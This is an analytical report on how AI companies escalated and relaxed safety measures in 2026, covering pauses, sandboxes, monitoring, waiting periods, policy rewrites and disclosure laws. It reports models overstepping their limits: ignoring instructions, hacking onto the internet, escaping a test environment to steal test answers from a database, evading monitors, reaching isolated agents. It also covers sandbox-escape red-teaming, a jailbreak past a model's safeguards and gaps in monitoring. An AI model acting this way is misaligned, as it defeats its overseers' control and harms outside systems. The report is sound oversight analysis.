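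As with jailbreak tests, if a model never oversteps in n independent runs, its true rate of overstepping could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that a model oversteps in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, a company needs about 3,000 clean runs, and the tasks must resemble real work closely enough that the model doesn't treat them differently.

Before testing a model, a company should set passing marks that include the highest acceptable rate for each kind of misbehaviour, with and without explicit instructions. The limits should be stricter for a model that can do more damage or is harder for the company's monitors to interpret. Publishing separate limits for GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised actions and false reports would have let outsiders check whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that its predecessor had missed.

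## Protections during training and internal use

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it still had the model and planned to train it further. Cancelling a launch doesn't prevent theft of the weights, or harm while the company trains, tests or uses the model internally.

Companies often run unreleased models with weaker safeguards than customers get. Testers, for example, need helpful-only versions to find out what a model can do. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* pointed out that an employee could use such a version for an attack or pass the weights to a foreign government, and that criminals who broke into the company could do the same. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared accidents involving internal models to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

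Sabotage of research would be harder to notice. The share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. A misaligned model doing that work could alter an experiment or hide an unwelcome result, and researchers might then build the next model on false findings.

### The rule for Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it, and requires development to halt until the company has specified those safeguards. This is a weak requirement for resuming, because a company can specify a safeguard long before it works. A restart is therefore better judged by which safeguards were operating when training resumed.

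OpenAI first applied the rule to Astra. The company wanted protection against the model's own unauthorised actions during development as well as after release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once staff start using a model for practical work, the model has access to more systems and its alignment matters more.

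### OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped internal use of an unreleased model built for long tasks. Among other incidents, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

A day later, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running without guardrails, had escaped from a test environment and broken into a Hugging Face database that held the answers to their test. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products used at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in, which would mean that its internal testing was more dangerous than its products.

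After the break-in, OpenAI stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each kind of work before allowing it to resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced this on 18 August, citing both the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI wrote of more capable models that "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow," as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

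The largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

The new monitoring is fast by the standards of human review but slow compared with an AI agent. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, so the sandbox has to contain it until then.

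It failed again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, describes an agent that reached a public chatbot during a search task, which led to a leak of users' images. Other incidents before the pause involved unauthorised access to government websites.

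OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It ended the pause after 11 days and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This implies that the pause began on 20 September, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the lapse to 2 September.

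Before restarting frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents exploited new software flaws and badly configured services to get out of their sandboxes, spread to other systems and connect to the internet. They also contacted agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from them. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

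OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route may still exist, which matters more as models get better at hacking.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The decision to restart therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's own judgement of its repairs.

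### Anthropic's delays and limits

Over the summer, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its training environments. In November, Amodei announced that the company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, Global News reported in *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The reason given in an October stock market filing, quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, was better protection against theft of the weights. Delaying training makes sense for this purpose, because weights can't be stolen before they exist. Amodei also gave alignment as a reason in his November essay.

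Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is hard to say how much safer this made the company without knowing how serious the problems were.

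In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's estimated pace of 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would normally make as much progress in six weeks as it once did in about 11. However, researchers can prepare data and improve training methods while they wait, so the finished model may be less than six weeks late.

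Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei didn't set a measurable standard for that progress, and outsiders would struggle to confirm the original schedule. He described the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### Steps that followed a finding and steps taken in advance

| Step | Date in 2026 | What prompted it |
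|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped internal use of its long-task model | Disclosed in July | The model had acted against its instructions |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Announced 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI held its largest training run | Until 28 August | The same incident and evidence |
| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
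| Anthropic postponed full internal use of one model | Announced 30 November | Testing and monitoring work were unfinished |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | November to at least January | Preventive, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before new models may help build successors | Announced 30 November | Preventive |

OpenAI's August decisions were partly an incident response and partly a safety escalation. The September pause was an incident response, although it also gave OpenAI time to look for other weaknesses. Anthropic's limit on internal use is harder to classify because the company may have found something worrying or may only have wanted to finish its checks.

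How a pause should end depends on whether it follows an incident or is preventive. After an incident, a company can repair the fault and test the repair, as OpenAI did in September. It should also look for related faults, because the same model may find another way out. A preventive pause has no specific fault to repair, so the company needs to say in advance what it must achieve before work resumes. Otherwise, it can decide that it has done enough whenever the delay becomes too expensive.

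### How far internal models ran ahead

A company that keeps training while it prepares a release usually has a better model than the one it sells. METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, gives unusually direct evidence of this. METR's researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They examined three unreleased systems, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively, The Indian Express reported.

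Model 2 had therefore been complete for at least three months when METR published its report. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later, METR's data already included a somewhat stronger internal model.

The gap matters more when progress is faster. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, a three-month lead equals almost six months of progress at the earlier rate (3 × 1.9 = 5.7). These dates don't measure the lead precisely, because finishing a training run isn't the same as having a product ready, and the three models may have had different purposes.

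Test scores also suggest a gap between Model 2 and the Mythos models. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlighted a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. The results don't simply track general ability, since the newer Mythos model scored lower. The newsletter suggested that Anthropic might be keeping Model 2 internal because it was specialised for the company's own work, because it was dangerous, or because releasing it would help competitors.

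Counting unreleased models also raised the estimated pace of progress. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR attributed its own higher figure to data from newer internal models. The difference is well within METR's margin of error, so it is weak evidence on its own. After allowing for more kinds of uncertainty, METR judged that the true figure could be close to 1.3 or 3.

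Staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain with the best internal model, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers.

Public reports can therefore give outsiders outdated information. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, before the company had finished Models 3 and 4. METR compared the public report with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company deciding whether it has crossed a threshold for automated research should assess its best internal model, since that is the one speeding up the work.

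### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei wants a law that would make frontier companies wait before they use a much more capable model to develop the next one. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend it. Companies could still use the model for safety work during the wait. He also wants companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and he would let regulators block either step if the risk was unacceptable.

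Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. Amodei said the company might lengthen it and argued that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Global News took the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors as well as improve safety.

The effect of a wait depends on how much of the research AI is doing. Suppose that AI does all of it, and that models improve at a speed proportional to the ability of the models the company may use. Suppose also that ability would double every four months without a wait. If *k* is the growth rate with no wait and *W* is the length of the wait, the new growth rate *r* satisfies:

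r = k × e^(−rW)

| Wait | Time for ability to double | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 8.0 times |
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| 60 days | 5.2 months | 4.9 times |
| 90 days | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

In this example, a 90-day wait cuts a year's growth almost in half, while a 14-day wait makes much less difference. The effect today would be smaller, because people still lead most of the research and can continue it with older models.

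A longer wait also gives outsiders time to examine a model. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, so a similar investigation would fit within 90 days but not 60 or 14.

The main weakness of Amodei's proposal is the exemption for safety work. A company might use its new model to find errors in training data so that the next model gives more honest answers. The same corrections could make the next model more capable. Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt from its 14-day rule. A law could require companies to record what they use a new model for and let an outside reviewer check a sample of those records.

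The phrase "much more capable" could also let a company train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them needed a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the full waiting period.

A proposal from November 2026 would have companies register a model's fingerprint with an auditor. The fingerprint could be a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The auditor could later check whether a file was the registered model without keeping a copy of the weights. Registration could help establish when a waiting period began and which model it covered.

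However, a hash shows only that a particular file existed by a certain date, not what the company used the model for or whether it had other models it never registered. Even a little further training would also produce a different hash. The auditor would need access to the company's computing records to tell whether staff had used the registered model, or a slightly altered copy, to build its successor.

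On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The industry would adjust the cap as it became more confident in its safety methods. One possible measure was perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't fully capture gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at research without approaching a cap based on perplexity.

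### Whether models should be public first

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports Amodei's waiting period but would add the condition that a company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Companies could still add safeguards before release, and they wouldn't have to release every model they train.

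Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for building other models. If a company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, he doubts they could catch a group of agents poisoning the training data for the next model. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, products and legal questions that doesn't speed up research, and companies may decide they will earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling their current models. Public use would also give people outside the company a chance to find problems and see how fast AI was advancing.

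The argument for protections during internal use is strong when the worry is the model's own behaviour. A company that doesn't trust a model to stay within its limits when customers use it has little reason to trust it with code that trains and monitors later models.

Patel's claim that the problems of public release are a subset of those in internal research is weaker when the worry is misuse, and it doesn't hold for every safeguard. Anthropic held back its new models because its misuse classifiers, which mainly defend against users who want dangerous help, weren't good enough. A company can vet its researchers and restrict what they do with a model, but it can't do that with millions of strangers. A model might therefore be too risky to release even if a small, closely watched team could use it safely.

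His rule would also give companies a reason to rush releases. Under it, Anthropic could not have used the models it held back from general release to build their successors. That would encourage the company to improve its classifiers, but it would also lose more by admitting that they weren't ready. Regulators would need to set the safety standard for release separately, so that a company couldn't start the 90-day clock by launching a poorly protected model.

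Public use might not test the abilities that matter most, either. Patel accepts that companies may want public models to refuse frontier AI research so that foreign competitors can't use them to catch up. But then 90 days of public use would show little about how the unrestricted version behaves when it helps build a successor. Outside evaluators would still have to test that version inside the company.

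## Loosening protections and rewriting the rules

Companies can lower protections by deciding that a particular model no longer needs them or by rewriting the rule that required them. A company should have evidence about a model and its safeguards before relaxing that model's protections. Companies that have rewritten their rules have more often pointed to what rivals were doing than to evidence of this kind.

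### When a model turns out to be less dangerous

Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. It does not appear to have done so. The policy's version history on Anthropic's website lists no such removal in the year after the launch, though this is weak evidence because the page mostly records changes to the policy. Zvi also expected the ASL-3 measures to continue across Anthropic's models in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company had little to gain from lifting them, since its newer models were more capable and its classifiers had become much cheaper to run.

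Before lifting protections, a company should have evidence at least as good as it would have needed to clear the model in the first place. For Opus 4, that would have taken a much larger uplift trial than the original, in which about nine people per group gave a ratio of 2.53. If the published ± figures are 95% margins, the size of a repeat trial that could put the whole interval below 2.8, Anthropic's lower level of concern, is roughly:

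People per group ≈ 9 × (0.56 ÷ ln(2.8 ÷ new ratio))²

Anthropic would need about 275 people in each group if the new trial also gave 2.53, or about 25 if it gave 2.0.

Testers repeating the tests would also have to use the best elicitation methods available by then, because attackers would have them too. A company should be slower to relax security for the weights than to relax a filter, since it can switch a filter back on but can't recover stolen weights.

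### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch because of a US government order, not because of Anthropic's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 12 June the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The company says it suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

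The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

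Fable 5 returned with stronger protections than it had at launch. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. It did not say which of these steps, if any, the government had required.

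If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier mostly blocked help that attackers could get elsewhere, and it hindered legitimate programmers. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion because its product was offline, although it says government testers also judged its old and new safeguards extremely strong.

The dispute dragged on partly because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. The same scores could help a company decide when to loosen a safeguard. If a blocked answer adds nothing to what other public models provide, the company has a good reason to stop blocking it.

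### Safeguards that block too much

Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It soon began to reduce that margin. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks, where the system hands a question to a less capable model, by about 85% in the company's tests. Users asking about lab results or symptoms, for example, would see far fewer fallbacks.

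A company needs more than an 85% reduction in fallbacks to justify loosening a safeguard. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 fallbacks involve real attempts at misuse. A better classifier could eliminate 8,500 fallbacks and still stop all 20 attempts, but removing 8,500 at random would let about 17 through. The company should therefore test the old and new versions on the same harmless questions and the same attacks, and publish both sets of results.

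According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the cybersecurity safeguards on that model produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because ordinary users could now use it to search for software flaws, though still not to develop attacks. Some of the reduction therefore came from a change in what Anthropic permitted rather than from a more accurate classifier. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 over a method of getting it to find flaws.

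The new permission may well have been sensible, since weaker models could already find many flaws. But Anthropic should report its effect separately, because the two kinds of change need different evidence. A company has to show that a more accurate classifier still catches the attacks the old one caught, and that a newly permitted activity gives attackers little extra help.

Users can help a company find mistakes only if they know when a safeguard is affecting their answers. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help with developing frontier language models and did not tell users it was doing so. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, the company made the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Fortune (2026) reported.

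### Opening a restricted model to more people

A company can also loosen protections once defenders have had time to use the model before attackers can. Before widening access, it should check how many of the serious flaws defenders found have fixes in use, whether attackers can already get similar help from other models, and whether the general version's safeguards have withstood testing by skilled outsiders.

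The company may not be free to loosen protections on its own. On 26 June, the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, four days before it lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners. Government approval adds a second check but doesn't replace safety evidence, since officials may favour domestic companies for other reasons.

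### Changing the rules shortly before a launch

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The earlier standard had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign state's control. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 in place.

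Anthropic published the revision before the launch and called it minor. But the revision made the standard easier to meet just when Anthropic had to show that it complied. On the day it activated ASL-3, Anthropic said it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders. It could have kept the old standard, admitted that it fell short on insiders, and set a date for fixing the problem. Outsiders would then have known that the launch involved an exception.

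Critics also accused Anthropic of breaking an earlier promise. Anthropic had said in its first policy, in 2023, that it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it activated ASL-3, it had published thresholds for abilities that would need stronger protections, but not a full list of those protections. In its favour, Anthropic had clarified the thresholds in a March 2025 revision and ruled out the need for ASL-4 before launching Opus 4. But the promise was useful because it would have made Anthropic choose the next set of protections before it had a model that needed them, and on that reading the company had not kept it.

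### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

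Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0. Under the new policy, it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

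The main replacements were regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal system by January 2027 that was at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Outsiders can check a goal like this more easily than a promise of "adequate" safeguards, but the company can miss or change a goal without having to stop training.

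Anthropic then revised the policy four times in less than five months:

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated research; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
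| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated research again |

Version 3.2 strengthened oversight, so not every revision loosened the policy. The freedom to pause in version 3.1 is much weaker than the old pledge, because Anthropic's leaders can choose not to use it. Zvi concluded that nothing in version 3.0 seemed likely to bind the company in an important way, and that the policy now depended mainly on trust.

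Zvi also argued that the change made trust harder, because people had relied on the old commitments when deciding how to treat Anthropic. He thought the reversal would make later agreements between companies and governments more difficult. But he gave the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the pledge.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

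These conditions make the clause narrower than it first appears. If a rival released an unprotected model that could guide novices through making a weapon, OpenAI's filters would protect people less, because some attackers would use the rival's model. But removing the filters could still add to the danger if OpenAI's model was more reliable, cheaper or available in more countries. OpenAI would have to show that relaxing its safeguards gave attackers almost nothing new.

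Even with its conditions, the clause could let several companies each loosen their rules a little in response to the others, with each describing its own contribution to the risk as small. An outside body could prevent this by comparing every adjustment with the original level of protection instead of the latest competitor's.

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said the rewrite was not solely a response to the Hugging Face break-in. It planned to monitor models more closely throughout development and to work on alignment and security safeguards earlier. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said affected training work could not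 proceed until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. It has already introduced safety cases and stage reviews, and on 18 November it wrote that it also monitors all internal uses that involve tools. These steps are stricter than the old rules in several respects. But the company wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, and outsiders can't yet tell which of the new steps will become requirements. Until OpenAI publishes the framework, it could drop some of these steps without visibly breaking a rule.

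### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's argument for dropping the pledge is that if one careful company paused, its rivals would continue, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also argues that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest of the industry.

Events in 2026 give the first premise some support, since Google kept releasing models while Anthropic held back its own. But rivals sometimes follow a careful company's example. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, OpenAI promised the same, although the newsletter thezvi reports that neither company has fully kept its promise.

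Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled when a rival would keep going. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes their model, in which a leader and a follower decide whether to pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. In some conditions both pause, and in others both race. Sometimes each would prefer to pause but fears that the other will cheat, a problem that reliable checks might solve. In the case Anthropic fears, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. The model suggests that the follower stops doing this when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse. So a company that pauses could make its rivals more likely to pause too by publishing the evidence that alarmed it.

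The second premise depends on how long the pause lasts. A company with a three-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead if its rivals keep to their usual pace. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, so a pause by the leader might also slow its rivals somewhat, even if they never agree to stop. The premise is stronger for a long pause with no fixed end, or for a company that is only slightly ahead.

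Anthropic's third premise was more convincing when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 for this reason, but that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A company that paused today could keep doing useful safety research on the models it already has, though it might still lose staff, customers and influence over legislation.

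An example with invented numbers shows how much influence over its rivals a careful company would need to justify continuing. Suppose its models have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and those of its two rivals have a 2% chance each. If these risks are independent, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 4.0% if the careful company pauses (1 − 0.98²) and 4.9% if it continues without changing its rivals' behaviour (1 − 0.99 × 0.98²). Continuing is safer only if it cuts each rival's risk by roughly a quarter, to below about 1.5%. A careful company could have that much effect, for example by developing a safeguard that everyone adopts, but it would need evidence that it had made its rivals safer.

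Even if all three premises hold, they justify an exception only when rivals are close behind with comparable models, so a company with a clear lead should still be bound by the commitment. Anthropic's policy still provides for delays in some competitive situations, but the company largely judges for itself whether it is in one.

### How the delays of late 2026 bear on it

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic held back new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. The old policy would have called for much the same. The company also delayed pretraining its next model without waiting for its rivals to agree. These decisions weaken the claim that a careful company can't realistically slow down alone, at least when the delay lasts only weeks.

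They are much weaker evidence about a long pause. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and Anthropic has not stopped all its research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller internal projects were continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

The main purpose of a binding pledge is to make a company stop when its leaders would rather continue, and a voluntary delay doesn't test that either. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The newsletter thezvi objected that he hadn't explained how the company would find this out, or why he was confident it would then stop.

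Amodei's proposed law would restore something close to the abandoned pledge for every frontier company. He considered limiting computing power for AI research, but Johnson reported that he preferred to block training or deployment when safeguards had not kept up with a model's abilities. A government body would decide when a pause was necessary. No American company could gain by ignoring the rule, which would remove much of the competitive argument against pausing. The law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei wants export controls on chips to preserve the American lead over them.

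His essay gives no specific thresholds, according to Diario TI, so a new agency would face the problem Anthropic has had with its own policy. It would have to define in advance what level of capability is too high, and then keep to that definition when a company had a finished model ready to sell.

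## What companies disclose and what outsiders can check

Most of what the public knows about an escalation comes from the company that made the decision. Laws in California and Europe now require companies to disclose some of this information, and a few outside evaluators have begun to check it from inside the companies.

### What companies publish, and when

Anthropic published its main evidence on Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. The system card gave test results alongside the scores that would have caused concern, and separate reports explained the ASL-3 decision and the safeguards against misuse. Outsiders could examine the reasoning in detail, but only once customers were using the model.

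OpenAI released its information about GPT-6 Astra in stages. It announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level, described its evidence on 1 September, and published the system card with the model on 3 September. The public had 27 days' notice of a possible Critical model, but no scores to examine for most of that time. OpenAI's launch-day overview included some unfavourable results. For example, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

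Risk reports follow their own schedule and cover several models at once, including some that the company uses only internally.

Companies publish system cards when they release models, so outsiders usually learn least when a model is withheld, which can make the strictest decisions the hardest to judge. OpenAI described the behaviour that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but gave no scores, and Anthropic has not named the models it held back in November.

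### What a company has good reason to withhold

The best reason for a company to keep test details secret is that some of them, such as a working jailbreak or a correct answer about making a weapon, could help an attacker. Readers don't need those details to judge the company's decision, and the company can still publish how many questions it asked, the passing mark, when it set that mark, and how the model scored.

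Security is also a good reason to withhold some details. Knowing exactly how a company limits the data leaving its computers would help a thief. The company can keep those settings secret and still publish an outside auditor's verdict on whether the controls met its standard.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions about why its research sped up are an example.

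The best compromise is to let an independent reviewer read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions change its conclusions. METR did this when it found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. A company that redacts a passage should also say what kind of information it removed and why.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any significant change within 30 days, along with the reasons for it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe outside evaluators' role in them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more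 than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models. The company sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but these summaries aren't public. It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

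The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cited Politico. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. AI agents can therefore break into another company's computers without their developer having to report it under the law.

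The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

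New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers added a requirement for outside audits in SB 315. An auditor can inspect evidence that the company leaves out of its public reports. But if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can still pass.

On 29 September 2026, the White House presented a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, President Trump used it to encourage companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but left open who would pay these outsiders and how much access they would get.

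| Measure | When it applies | Maximum penalty | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No outside audit; many incidents without injuries are exempt |
| EU AI Act | Duties for new models since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Full reports go to the regulator, not the public; models used only internally may be exempt |
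| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Companies still write their own frameworks |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None | Voluntary; no common standard for access or publication |

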